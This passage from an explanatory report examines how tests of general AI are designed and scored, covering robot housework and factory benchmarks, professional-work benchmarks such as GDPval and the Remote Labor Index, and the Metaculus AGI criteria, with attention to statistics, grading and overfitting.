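This shows that a person can have general intelligence without being able to use her hands, but not that she could have acquired it without ever having a body. She learned how cups and liquids behave by handling them. Adams and colleagues mention the view that a machine would have to learn in the same way, but they don't insist on it. A test doesn't have to settle the question in advance, because if a machine needs a body to learn physical common sense, one that has never had a body should make mistakes when it directs somebody else's hands.

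### Borrowing a body

Adams and colleagues suggested that until robots improve, a test could replace the most basic physical skills with a simplified system or "even a human surrogate". They also praised the RoboCup football leagues in which every team used the same commercial robot and could change only its software.

Giving every AI system the same robot would make a coffee test a fairer comparison, but all of them may fail if the robot is too clumsy. Examiners could check by having a person control the same robot remotely. If she can make coffee in 18 homes out of 20 and the AI manages only four, the robot's body isn't the main problem. If she also manages only four, examiners learn little about the AI from the test.

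A human helper has much better hands than a robot, but can also do the thinking for the AI. If the helper wears a camera and an earpiece and the AI just tells him to make some coffee, his success shows nothing about the AI's ability. If the AI has to dictate the movement of every finger, the task would be a struggle even for an intelligent adult. The most useful instructions lie between these extremes, such as "open the cupboard on the left" or "pour until I tell you to stop". The helper must not offer advice or correct a bad instruction unless someone could get hurt.

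The helper would still do some of the thinking without noticing, for example by tightening his grip on a wet cup. Examiners can estimate how much this matters by giving similar helpers different directors. Suppose helpers succeed in 6 homes out of 20 when they follow a fixed recipe, 18 when another adult directs them, and 17 when the AI does. Most of the improvement over the recipe then comes from the AI, and it directs the work about as well as a person.

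That result would satisfy someone who defines AGI by mental ability, at least for this task, but not someone who defines it by the jobs a machine can take over, because the householder still has to pay a person to make the coffee.

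## How robots are scored on physical tasks

The coffee test, as proposed, leaves most of its rules open. Researchers who test robots have to decide on the number of trials, the scoring and the time limit before they can report a result.

In a typical trial, a tester puts the objects in their starting positions, gives the robot an instruction and starts a clock. The trial ends when the robot finishes, gets stuck or runs out of time. The tester then compares the room with a list of goals and repeats the process.

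### Why physical trials are hard to run

A computer can show the same grid puzzle to a thousand models, but a tester cannot reset a kitchen exactly between robot trials. Putting a cup back two centimetres closer to the robot makes the next trial slightly easier. The tester also has to clean up anything the robot spilled before starting again.

Simulation removes most of the work of running repeated trials. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up that restores a simulated house to its starting state in about ten seconds. With eight machines, it could run 1,000 trials in about 20 hours for about $300. If each attempt took six minutes and each reset took five, the same number of trials on one real robot would take 183 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days, with a person present throughout. Simulated rooms need careful resets too, because an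 appliance that the robot opened in one trial can otherwise still be open in the next.

A robot's score also depends on its body. A program that can't pick up a coin with a wide gripper might manage it with narrow fingertips, so when two laboratories use different arms and cameras, the higher score may be due to better hardware. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a control model that it said could adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. This would make it easier to run the same model on several robots, but a fair comparison would have to give every model the same amount of data.

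A robot's score also depends on whether the tester counts attempts in which a person helped. Suppose a robot fills 100 trays with parts and gets 96 right, but in ten of those 96, a technician freed a part stuck between its fingers. The robot scores 96% if the assisted trays count as successes. If they don't, it scores 86%, which is the share it filled correctly on its own.

Speed also matters in physical tasks. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 can take any amount of time between moves, but a pan on a hot stove keeps heating while a robot computes its next action.

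### How little a few trials prove

A robot that loads a dishwasher 30 times without a failure could still fail one time in ten on average. At that failure rate, the chance of 30 straight successes is 0.9^30, or about 4%.

To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, a tester can look for the rate *p* at which 30 straight successes would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05

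A robot that succeeds in all 30 trials of a task could still have a failure rate as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure. These limits hold only if the trials are a fair sample of the robot's future work, so 30 successes in one kitchen are little evidence of how it would perform in others.

Robots' scores can vary widely when they are based on few trials. In *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested their system on simulated household tasks in three rounds, with ten trials of each task per round. It succeeded at unloading a car nine times in one round, six in another and ten in the third, so a single round could have made it look nearly perfect or barely adequate. Even a system with a steady success rate of 83%, the average of the three rounds, would have at least one round with six successes or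 fewer about a fifth of the time.

Averaging over many tasks makes scores much more consistent. Across all 100 tasks (1,000 trials per round), the system's success rate had a standard deviation of only one percentage point between rounds.

### Simulated housework

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), for which He and colleagues built their system, is a contest in its second year. It has 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, set in seven simulated houses. Most teams use a simulated robot with a wheeled base and two arms. The organisers provide 200 demonstrations of each task, recorded by people who operated the simulated robot remotely. During the test, a robot's program receives only camera images, depth measurements and readings from the robot's own body.

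The ranking uses partial credit, which the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* defines as the share of a task's goal conditions that hold at the end of the trial. Suppose a task has four conditions, which are that each of three pies is in the freezer and that the freezer door is closed. A robot that puts away every pie but leaves the door open meets three of the four conditions and scores 0.75.

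BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* argues that partial credit compares systems more smoothly than a simple success rate. This helps when most attempts fail, because it separates a robot that nearly finishes from one that never finds the freezer, though both fail the task and leave three pies to thaw. Partial credit also depends on how the designers divide up a task. According to Larchenko and colleagues, two tasks that involve attaching parts give no credit for a part that is almost attached.

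The contest therefore reports full success separately. The table gives results on hidden test instances, in which objects and robots start from positions the organisers haven't released.

| Year | Team | Tasks | Full success | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Robot Learning Collective (first) | 50 | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| 2025 | The North Star (fourth) | 50 | 7.6% | 0.120 |
| 2026 | The North Star (first) | 100 | 48.2% | 0.683 |
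| 2026 | IF1001 (second, He and colleagues) | 100 | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| 2026 | Cyber (third) | 100 | 39.6% | 0.596 |
| 2026 | Anyverse (fourth) | 100 | 32.0% | 0.498 |
| 2026 | Autolab (fifth) | 100 | 30.9% | 0.495 |
| 2026 | XYRobot (sixth) | 100 | 28.9% | 0.484 |

The best success rate nearly quadrupled in a year, and easier tasks can't explain the rise. On public test instances, the system by He and colleagues completed 38.1% of trials on the 50 tasks from 2025, while the 2025 winner completed 11.2% with a third more time. The newer system did only slightly better on the 50 new tasks, completing 43.8% of trials.

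Since each full success counts as 1, the winner's two figures imply that its failed attempts averaged about 0.39, so it had usually done some of the job when it failed.

#### Public scores and selected scores

Developers can test their systems on the public instances as often as they like, which makes those scores less reliable. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics, reports that a system called A²-MEAS fully succeeded in 45.4% of public trials. The Anyverse entry, listed under the same system name, scored 32.0% on the hidden instances. With at least 1,000 trials on each set, the 13-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The developers may have tuned the system to the public instances, or the paper may describe a later version than the one they entered. The scores of He and colleagues were almost identical on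 the two sets, so a drop isn't inevitable.

Choosing the best results afterwards can raise a score much more. He and his colleagues took the best result from their earlier tests for each starting position, which gave a success rate of 79.5%, compared with 40.9% for a fixed version of the system. They present the higher figure as an optimistic upper bound, and the contest's rules forbid entrants to submit results selected this way.

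#### How unfamiliar the tasks are

A robot in the contest meets new arrangements of objects, but its developers know all 100 tasks in advance and can train it on 200 demonstrations of each. The leading systems make heavy use of this advance knowledge. For example, He and colleagues trained 17 add-on networks, each for a group of five or six tasks, and their system chooses which one to load by the task's number. In one comparison, these networks raised the rate of full success from 21.3% to 26.9%.

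Larchenko and colleagues' trained model has a learned code for each of the 100 tasks, and someone has to give it the right code because it doesn't read instructions. This is reasonable for a contest with a fixed list of tasks, but the developers would have to extend the model before a householder could use it for a 101st chore.

Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, control a robot on 14 tasks on which their trained model had done badly. Astra's average partial-credit score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the trained model. The team chose some of the tasks because Astra had already done better on them, so the comparison exaggerates its general advantage. Astra had also practised each task, using human demonstrations and a simulator that could return to any saved moment.

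He and colleagues cite another system, by SenseNova and collaborators, in which Astra attempted each of the 100 tasks once and completed 37%. That is close to the third-placed team's score, but with only 100 trials, the plausible range for the success rate is roughly 28% to 47%. The attempts also used public instances, and Astra had notes prepared from the demonstrations.

#### Time in a simulated house

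Each trial has a time limit of 1.5 times the length of the average human demonstration. The demonstrations last just under six minutes on average, so the average limit is nearly nine minutes of simulated time. The simulation advances in steps of a thirtieth of a second, and a rule update from the BEHAVIOR Challenge in October 2026 allows one second of computing time per step. The longest task can therefore take about 10.85 hours of computing for less than 22 minutes in the simulated house.

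Astra needed a lot of that extra time. In Larchenko and colleagues' trials, the simulation paused while Astra was thinking, and a typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events in the house. The contest therefore gives a slow system credit for tasks it might fail in a real kitchen, where soup could boil over while the robot is thinking. Slowness matters less for tasks where the objects stay still, such as tidying a shelf.

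### Real robots in different laboratories

When two programs run on different robots, a tester can't easily separate the quality of the programs from that of the hardware. RoboArena, a test for real robots, partly avoids this problem by comparing programs in pairs. A paper by He and colleagues describes the test as double-blind and distributed across sites.

In a blind pairwise comparison, two programs attempt the same task, and an evaluator picks the better attempt without knowing which program produced it. If both run on the same robot in the same room, neither has a hardware advantage. The organisers can then combine comparisons from many laboratories into one ranking, even if the rooms and objects differ between laboratories.

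Evaluators still need many paired comparisons to tell which program is better. If they prefer program A to program B in 14 of 20 comparisons, the result isn't decisive, because two equally good programs would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

Ranking programs against each other doesn't show how well the best one works. A program that drops a plate in 60% of trials would come first if its rivals dropped it in 80%. A person could enter the ranking only by operating the robot remotely, so their result would depend as much on skill with the controls as on skill at the task.

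A newer benchmark, RoboDojo, combines trials on real robots with simulated tests of memory, precision and long tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* cites a 42-task RoboDojo evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra ranked above all 40 public control programs in the comparison, though it still had trouble with precision and dynamic control. The result is good evidence that a general model can compete with specialised robot programs, but the ranking doesn't show how the model compares with people.

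### Everyday tasks on a tabletop

The same paper reports trials closer to household work, again with real robots. The developers compared A²-WLA, the part of their system that generates movements, with π0.5, a widely used robot control model from the company Physical Intelligence. The trials covered 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, including storing and fetching objects, preparing food, and using tools. Each system attempted every task 20 times. A²-WLA succeeded in 57.9% of its attempts, and π0.5 in 26.7%.

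With 240 attempts per system, the difference is too large to be luck. The result for any one task is much less certain. If a robot succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The comparison also doesn't measure how either robot would do in a home it had never seen, because the tests may use household settings that the developers used for training.

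In a longer test, the robot prepared pour-over coffee, which took about four minutes. To help it recover from mistakes with the filter, the developers added a small network that uses the robot's recent history to adjust its next attempt. With this network, the robot recovered in 94 of 100 trials at one step and 82 of 100 at another, compared with 14 and 8 without it.

These figures are strong evidence that the network helps a robot correct two particular mistakes, but they don't measure how often a robot succeeds in making coffee. If the two recoveries are independent, a robot that needed both in one run would complete both about 77% of the time, and it could still fail at another step in the recipe. The coffee test would also take place in an unfamiliar house.

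### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, on 10 November 2026. Its most prominent result came from two working Mercedes-Benz factories, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. Google DeepMind called the trial a pilot and reported a 96% success rate, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026).

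The news reports don't define a success, and the definition could make a large difference. Suppose a tray holds ten brackets. A robot that places 96% of brackets correctly fills only about 66% of trays without an error. To fill 96% of trays without an error, it must place about 99.6% of brackets correctly.

The reports also don't give the number of attempts. A robot that succeeds in 24 of 25 attempts has a measured success rate of 96%, but its true rate could be as low as 80%. If it succeeds in 960 of 1,000, its true rate is likely between about 95% and 97%.

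According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), the robots worked autonomously and could correct deviations without human intervention. That description is encouraging, but it doesn't include how often staff had to clear a jam or restart a robot, or how such trials affected the 96%.

The robot had already practised the job, though the factories may have been new to it. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said the models improved markedly during a few weeks of additional training and then lost very little performance when they moved to the Mercedes-Benz lines. If so, the robot coped with a change of surroundings, which is an achievement because a different bin or different lighting can impair a robot's performance. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, goes further and describes its models as "using their intelligence to figure out new situations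 on the fly", but success at a task the robot had practised for weeks is weak evidence for that.

Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. It reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier versions, depending on the task. These are relative increases, so a rise of 100% could mean going from 40% to 80%, or from 5% to 10%. On any task where the rate doubled, the earlier version must have failed at least half the time.

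The new model was also 20% to 30% faster than its predecessors, but none of the reports includes a time for a Mercedes-Benz worker sorting the same brackets.

### How close the tests come to human work

| Test | Latest result | New to the robot | Human help during trials | Human time on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR 2026 | 48.2% full success | Starting positions only | None | Yes, by remote control of the simulated robot |
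| RoboDojo, 42 tasks | Astra ranked above 40 programs | Not clear | Not clear | None reported |
| 12 tabletop tasks | 57.9% success | Not clear | Not clear | None reported |
| Mercedes-Benz pilot | 96% success (company's figure) | Possibly the factories, but not the job | Described as autonomous | None reported |

BEHAVIOR comes closest to a direct comparison with people, because its time limits are based on how long human operators took using the same simulated body. The best program is allowed 50% longer than their average time but still fails to finish the task in more than half of its attempts. It performs well below the operators, although their demonstrations didn't measure how often a person would succeed on a first try. If the organisers left out failed recordings, the difference is smaller than it looks.

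A program that matched the human operators' times might still be far slower than a person working by hand. An operator controlling two robot arms remotely can't feel the edge of a plate, and also has to steer the robot's base, torso and grippers. A contest can fairly judge the program against her time because both have the same mechanical limits. But an employer deciding whether to buy a robot would want to know how long the task takes her by hand.

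The Mercedes-Benz pilot, by contrast, uses real brackets and bins on a real production line, where a failure can hold up actual work. A human baseline would also be easy to get. Observers could count how many trays an experienced worker and the robot each fill correctly in a shift, and how often somebody has to help. If the robot matched the worker, that would be good evidence that it can sort brackets as well as a human.

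A high score on one physical task would be poor evidence of how well a robot could do other jobs. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, said developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and a broad range of abilities, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Her colleague Kanishka Rao expected the last 4% of errors to be hard to remove even in repetitive work. A person who sorts brackets can usually sweep the floor or pack a box after a short explanation, but none of these tests measures whether a robot can do the same.

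## Tests built from paid professional work

In 2005, Nils Nilsson proposed the *employment test*, which measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the passage. The test covers jobs of every kind, and those Nilsson listed in his lecture slides include manual jobs as well as receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

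As MIRI points out, Nilsson required only evidence that a machine could do a job, not that employers had replaced anyone with it. One reason was that many jobs of his day would probably disappear, as making buggy whips had. MIRI suggested giving the machine a vocational exam for each job on a list. In the US, for example, a would-be lorry driver has to pass a written exam and a driving exam. MIRI admitted that this approach was a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But it expected an AGI to train for them much faster than a person could, because it would have a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep.

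A company could raise Nilsson's fraction by building a separate machine for every job. Nilsson argued instead for general systems that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. A teachable machine also stays useful when the jobs change. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the electronic calculator, which took over the work of people who did sums for a living. Those people learned other jobs, which the calculator couldn't do.

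Recent tests use pieces of paid work, which a computer can finish and send back as files. Nobody has yet tested a machine on a long list of whole jobs.

### Comparing a model's work with an expert's

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who based the tasks on their own work. Each task went through at least three human reviews. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

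The model receives a written request, usually with some files. In one task, summarised by Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to send a prospective client a quote. The model gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, but can't ask the client anything. It has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and return a finished spreadsheet.

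An expert in the same occupation then sees the request, the model's work and a professional's work, without being told which is which. The expert picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison took over an hour. The graders could sometimes guess the author because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the original study, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons on the 220 public tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham.

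The 74% is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the expert's or called a tie, not the share of tasks it can do. A model exactly as good as the experts would score 57%, from the 14% of comparisons that were ties and half of the remaining 86%. GPT-5.2 Pro did clearly better than that, but a model can beat a poor piece of human work without producing anything a client could use.

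Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model saves. Suppose an expert lets the model try a task, checks the result, and does the whole task herself if the model's version isn't better than a human's. Her expected time is:

model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task herself

On the public tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to check it. GPT-5 took about 5 minutes and won 39% of the time. If an expert checks its output and redoes the task whenever it loses, the expected total is 5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Using GPT-5 therefore made the expert only 1.12 times faster, even though GPT-5 was 90 times faster than her. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed her down. The formula slightly understates how much the models help, because an expert can often repair a flawed draft instead of starting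 again.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own adaptation of GDPval and ranks the models with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, this means graders would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have stopped when it could still have improved its work. This kind of ranking doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

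### Accepting or rejecting a whole project

The Remote Labor Index comes from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote projects, and added a few dozen examples from elsewhere. The 240 projects include product design, architecture, animation, music and data analysis. The projects took people 29 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

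The AI receives the client's brief, the input files, a list of file formats the evaluators can open, and instructions not to ask questions. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The final score, called the *automation rate*, is the percentage of projects accepted. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

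Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because they rejected nearly all the work. Two evaluators who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the evaluations were reliable. They reviewed every project that the evaluators had accepted, and re-evaluated a random sample of 50 projects without finding any that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

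The table shows the best published scores on both tests.

| Date | GDPval, wins and ties | Remote Labor Index, projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Mid-2026 | no data | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the top score in July as 16.1%. That early figure covered 218 of the projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

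Better models explain only part of this rise. In the original tests, sessions in the researchers' own computer-use harness ended after an hour by default. The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two had $50. The Center for AI Safety chose the larger budget because Fable 5 costs more to run, but it hasn't separated the effect of the model from that of the set-up. The $150 budget is also close to the fee for a typical project, since half of the projects cost $200 or less.

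The projects aren't a random sample of freelance work, although The Decoder's headline described the result as "16 percent of freelance jobs". Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes the score lower than it would be for freelance work as a whole. They also left out projects that require talking to clients or working in a team, which may make it higher. The research group Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Not enough info" in its review, *Remote Labor Index*.

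### How one model scored 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. One of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index helps explain the difference. A client supplies a scanned floor plan from a land registry, photos of the rooms and some measurements. She wants a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

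If she had asked instead for a spreadsheet comparing the prices of baths, tiles and taps, with a short recommendation, the task would have been much like one in GDPval. A model can search for the prices, put them in a table and check its sums. An expert might well prefer the result to a spreadsheet that a tired designer made in an afternoon.

The real project requires the model to work out from a scan where the walls are, build the room in 3D software, and look at the result closely enough to notice that the door hits the bath. The bathroom in the picture also has to match the size and shape of the one on the plan. When GPT-5.5 tried this project, it made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so the client would have had nothing to give a builder.

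The scoring rules widen the gap. In a GDPval comparison, good analysis can make up for an ugly chart, whereas a freelance client may reject the whole project because of one serious fault. If a project has five essential parts and a model gets each right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 33% of the time.

The evidence is mixed on whether longer projects are harder for models. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that took people less than two hours and worse as the tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall on projects that took people longer, and the kind of work seems to matter more than how long it takes a person. The Center for AI Safety notes that current models can finish some digital art or coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

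### What happens in real offices

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. The 11 tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find relevant background and use the organisation's tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting about 65% of the scoring criteria on average.

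An employee who regularly handed in only two-thirds of what her manager asked for wouldn't keep the job for long. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, in a later round, none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included the two models that led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. This is direct evidence that models with high benchmark scores can still do inadequate work, though it comes from a few tasks at one research organisation.

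OpenAI has published figures on how well its AI does AI research, which is paid work for its own staff. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In November, OpenAI reported that its AI had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. The success rate varied widely by type of work.

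The 46% is self-reported, and OpenAI sells the models it is measuring. If researchers mainly gave the AI tasks they expected it to complete, the figure would overstate how well it would do on their work as a whole. The average could also hide large differences between kinds of task. If half the tasks were of a kind the AI completed 85% of the time and the other half of a kind it completed 7% of the time, the average would still be 46%, but a manager could safely delegate only the first kind.

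A much larger study suggests that progress is at least broad. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many jobs and over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. They found that performance mostly improved gradually across many tasks, with little sign of AI suddenly mastering a narrow group of them. The study included only tasks that a language model could attempt, so the result doesn't extend to physical work.

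### Tasks are not jobs

These tests all count tasks, whereas Nilsson wanted to count jobs, which also involve working out what needs doing. The account manager in the GDPval example may have to notice that a client has gone quiet, find out why, and decide that a quote would help. The model receives the request after somebody has done this.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much clear instructions matter. They cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

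APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, places each task among files from unrelated projects, as on a real office computer, so models have to find the relevant context themselves. The best score in February 2026 was 30%. The tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and the designers revised them to be hard for AI, so the low score may not be due only to the unrelated files.

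Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores on these benchmarks wouldn't mean that AI could replace whole professions. They expect that workers would spend less time producing things and more time delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Patwardhan and colleagues accept that GDPval covers only well-specified, self-contained work, and say that later versions will be more interactive. They defend measuring tasks anyway because technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through the economy, so employment figures would show a machine's abilities too late. That is a good reason to run the test, but a task score still doesn't measure how many jobs a machine can do.

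### Polish and costly mistakes

Graders may also prefer work that merely looks professional. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and appearance and GPT-5 for accuracy, but Claude had the higher overall score. When they gave GPT-5 extra instructions, mostly about checking its formatting, the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

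Patwardhan and colleagues count style and appearance as part of professional quality. This is reasonable, since a client would be right to complain about a report full of black squares. But a neat spreadsheet can contain a wrong number, and a grader who spends an hour on seven hours of work may miss it. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent only 11 minutes on average. Mazeika and colleagues say this was enough because most AI work had obvious faults, but they expect checking to take longer as the work improves.

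AI graders seem worse than people at detecting work that only looks good. The Center for AI Safety built an AI grader and adjusted it until it accepted about as many projects from older models as people did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had accepted 6.3%. To detect GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a grader has to open and inspect the 3D file, and current models are still poor at using the software this requires.

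Even a careful grader's preference may not show how serious a mistake is. When GPT-5 lost a GDPval comparison, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts how serious the failure was. The most common answer was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. About 3% of the failures were catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, catastrophic failures made up at most about 1.8% of all its work.

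The average counts a catastrophic failure the same as a slightly dull report, though their costs are very different. A company that used GPT-5's work without checking it would save about $360 per task in an expert's time, or nearly $20,000 over 55 tasks. One catastrophe costing more than that would wipe out the saving. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out such costs. They also didn't measure how often the human experts made catastrophic mistakes, so it isn't clear how much worse GPT-5 was.

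### Learning a new job during the test

A model can write a good insurance report because it quickly learns what a new client needs, or because it trained on thousands of them. The client may not care which, but the difference matters under ARC Prize's definition of AGI. It also matters under Nilsson's test, because he wanted machines that people could teach.

Another problem is that about 5% of GDPval tasks are written as if from a date that has now passed, according to Brand and Burnham. One task asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A newer model can look up what happened, while the professional who wrote the original report had to forecast it.

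Mazeika and colleagues argue that a system able to do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have general mental skills, and could therefore learn new jobs as they appeared. This is plausible, but it assumes the system hasn't overfitted, which is much of what a test would have to show. Keeping the test projects private doesn't rule out overfitting, because a model can practise on similar ones, as it can with ARC.

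In January 2026, Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, proposed a test that covers learning a job as well as doing it. In his Turing-AGI test, described in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, a judge designs several days of remote work, which the machine does on an ordinary computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. It might train as a call centre operator, then take calls while receiving feedback. A skilled human does the same work under the same conditions, and the machine passes if it does as well.

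Ng keeps the work secret beforehand because developers end up tuning their models to any fixed set of tasks, even if only indirectly. He would be pleased if every current system failed, since he thinks exaggerated claims about AGI are misleading students and company directors.

His proposal doesn't specify how many jobs a machine must learn or how the judge should compare it with the human, and either choice could change the verdict. Passing the test as a call centre operator would show little about whether the machine could learn bookkeeping, so different judges would need to try it on several unrelated jobs.

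Suppose the judge invents a broadband company with an unusual refund policy. An AI and an experienced operator who is new to the company each take 50 calls a day for three days. The table shows how many refund decisions each gets right.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 30 | 42 | 47 | 119 |
| AI | 40 | 41 | 40 | 121 |

The AI has the higher total and would pass if the judge looked only at that. But it has learned almost nothing from the feedback. It started well because its training had already covered how call centres usually handle refunds, and it still gets ten calls wrong on the last day, compared with the human's three. The judge could make the difference clearer by changing the refund policy on the third morning and counting how many calls each takes to adjust.

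## Combining physical and professional tasks in one test

A machine may do physical work well but be unable to do professional work, or the reverse. A robot that makes good coffee, for example, may be unable to prepare an invoice. To test for roughly the breadth of human ability, a designer can put both kinds of work into a *task battery*, a set of different tasks whose results are combined into one verdict or score. That verdict or score depends on which tasks are included, who sets them, and how far success at one can make up for failure at another.

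### Four tests for one system

The best-known battery with a physical task comes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. One of its questions asks when the first general AI system will appear, and it defines such a system by four tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, gives them in full. A single system must be able to:

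- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio files, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it;
- control a suitable robot and follow instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer.

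The system must also be "unified", which rules out a bundle of four separate programs, each built for one test. It should be able to explain an exam answer, for example, or name the parts of the car and report its progress as it builds.

Language models have probably met the exam criterion, since Google reported an average of just over 90% for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023. The version on Manifold also requires at least 75% in every subject, but a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average. Under the newer wording, a system could pass with 94% in 54 subjects and scores no better than guessing in the other three.

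The best models can probably pass the programming test too, although developers now mostly report scores on newer benchmarks. They are less likely to pass the Turing test. Fooling people in a short chat isn't enough, because this test lasts two hours, which gives a determined judge time to return to earlier answers and look for contradictions.

The model car is probably the hardest part. Epoch AI reports that robots already deliver food and move goods around warehouses, but that most handling and assembly tasks are still largely confined to the lab. The Metaculus question was still open in late October 2026, so Metaculus had not accepted any system as meeting all four criteria.

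Metaculus's rules for resolving the question are looser than its list of requirements suggests. Metaculus asks for a system that can "reliably" pass the Turing test but accepts a single demonstration, and it also accepts a single demonstration of assembling the model car. A robot that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and its developer could film only the successful attempt.

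A developer can settle the question without a demonstration by making a "confident credible statement" that its system meets the criteria. A majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts can also settle it. Because a developer's statement is enough, the forecasts are partly predictions of what companies will claim. The announcements by Brockman and Huang in 2026 shouldn't count, because neither man claimed that a system could pass these four tests.

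### The forecasts

In the table below, the middle half has a quarter of the forecast probability before it and a quarter after it. The February 2025 figures come from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

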